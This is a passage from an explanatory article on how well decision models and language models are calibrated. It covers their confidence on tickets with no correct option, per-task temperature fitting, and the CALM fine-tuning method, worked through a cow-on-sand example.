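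The ticket comes with a rule but lacks a fact, the tier, and a careful reader can see this from the ticket and the question alone. In the cow-on-sand example, by contrast, the photograph shows all the facts, but the training labels didn't determine the rule, and nothing in the photograph reveals this. A model could learn to split its probability between answers on incomplete tickets if similar training tickets had different labels, just as a classifier learns from noisy labels. That would not make it unsure about a cow on sand. Jev's 0.89 is still a warning that confidence can remain high even when the gap is visible in the input.

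In another test, Sharma and colleagues asked which department should handle a ticket but left the correct department out of the options. Jev's average confidence was 0.99 on ordinary tickets and 0.89 on these, which separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The largest Kev model's confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.43, with an AUROC of 0.99. Jev was the worst of the six decision models at separating the groups, although it was the best, or tied for best, at ranking its own errors on every question in the main calibration test. A score that ranks errors well may be poor at identifying questions with no correct option.

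The options can create something closer to concept ambiguity when their names and descriptions conflict. Each department has a name, such as "billing", and a description, and normally the two agree. When Sharma and colleagues removed the descriptions, Jev still chose the right department for 87 per cent of tickets, so the name was usually enough. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues showing that a decision model can follow an option's name instead of its description. A researcher could swap the descriptions of two departments to create a conflict input without retraining, then check whether confidence falls.

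### Temperatures on new tasks

A further problem is that people use the same language model for many tasks, which may need different temperatures. Sharma and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each question on half of the items and tested it on the other half. For one version of Laya, a small open model, the best temperature was 5.04 for ticket priority and 0.71 for naming the type of attack in an email. No single value could correct both, because the ticket-priority scores had to be softened and the attack-type scores sharpened.

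Some decision models have built-in temperatures. Laya uses 0.10 for questions with 11 or more options, which turns a logit gap of 0.5 into a gap of 5. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on finding the right passage among many, its accuracy fell almost to zero before the number of options reached 100. The low temperature made Laya confident in its errors but did not cause them. The Kev models, by contrast, have built-in temperatures of 2.1 to 2.4, which lower the confidence of every answer, and the models were underconfident on most of the benchmark.

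Preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between alternative answers, tends to make chatbots overconfident. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted to these models on one domain does not carry over to another. They propose a replacement called CALM and report that it calibrates well on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a particular advantage outside the training domain.

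CALM adjusts the model itself during fine-tuning. One part of the procedure minimises the usual cross-entropy on labelled training data, and the other raises the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which need no labels. Temperature-like settings for each output connect the two parts.

The new domains in such tests are different subjects or data sets, so they don't isolate conflict inputs. In the two-feature model, CALM's effect on a cow on sand would depend on the held-out pictures, which Jin and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the training data. If those data are confounded, raising the entropy on the held-out pictures would move the weights back along the line that training follows, so r would stay at 0.8 and confidence would fall on every picture.

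The result would be different if the held-out pictures were unlabelled and all showed cows on sand or camels on grass. Entropy is highest on these pictures when their margin is zero, while cross-entropy still requires a large margin on the training pictures. With strengths of 3 and 1, a classifier can meet both conditions by giving the animal three times the weight of the ground. Its r is then zero, so it is undecided about every conflict input but still confident about agreement inputs. The information about the conflict would come from the unlabelled pictures, as it does in D-BAT. Jin and colleagues did not design CALM for this purpose, and the calculation covers only the linear model.
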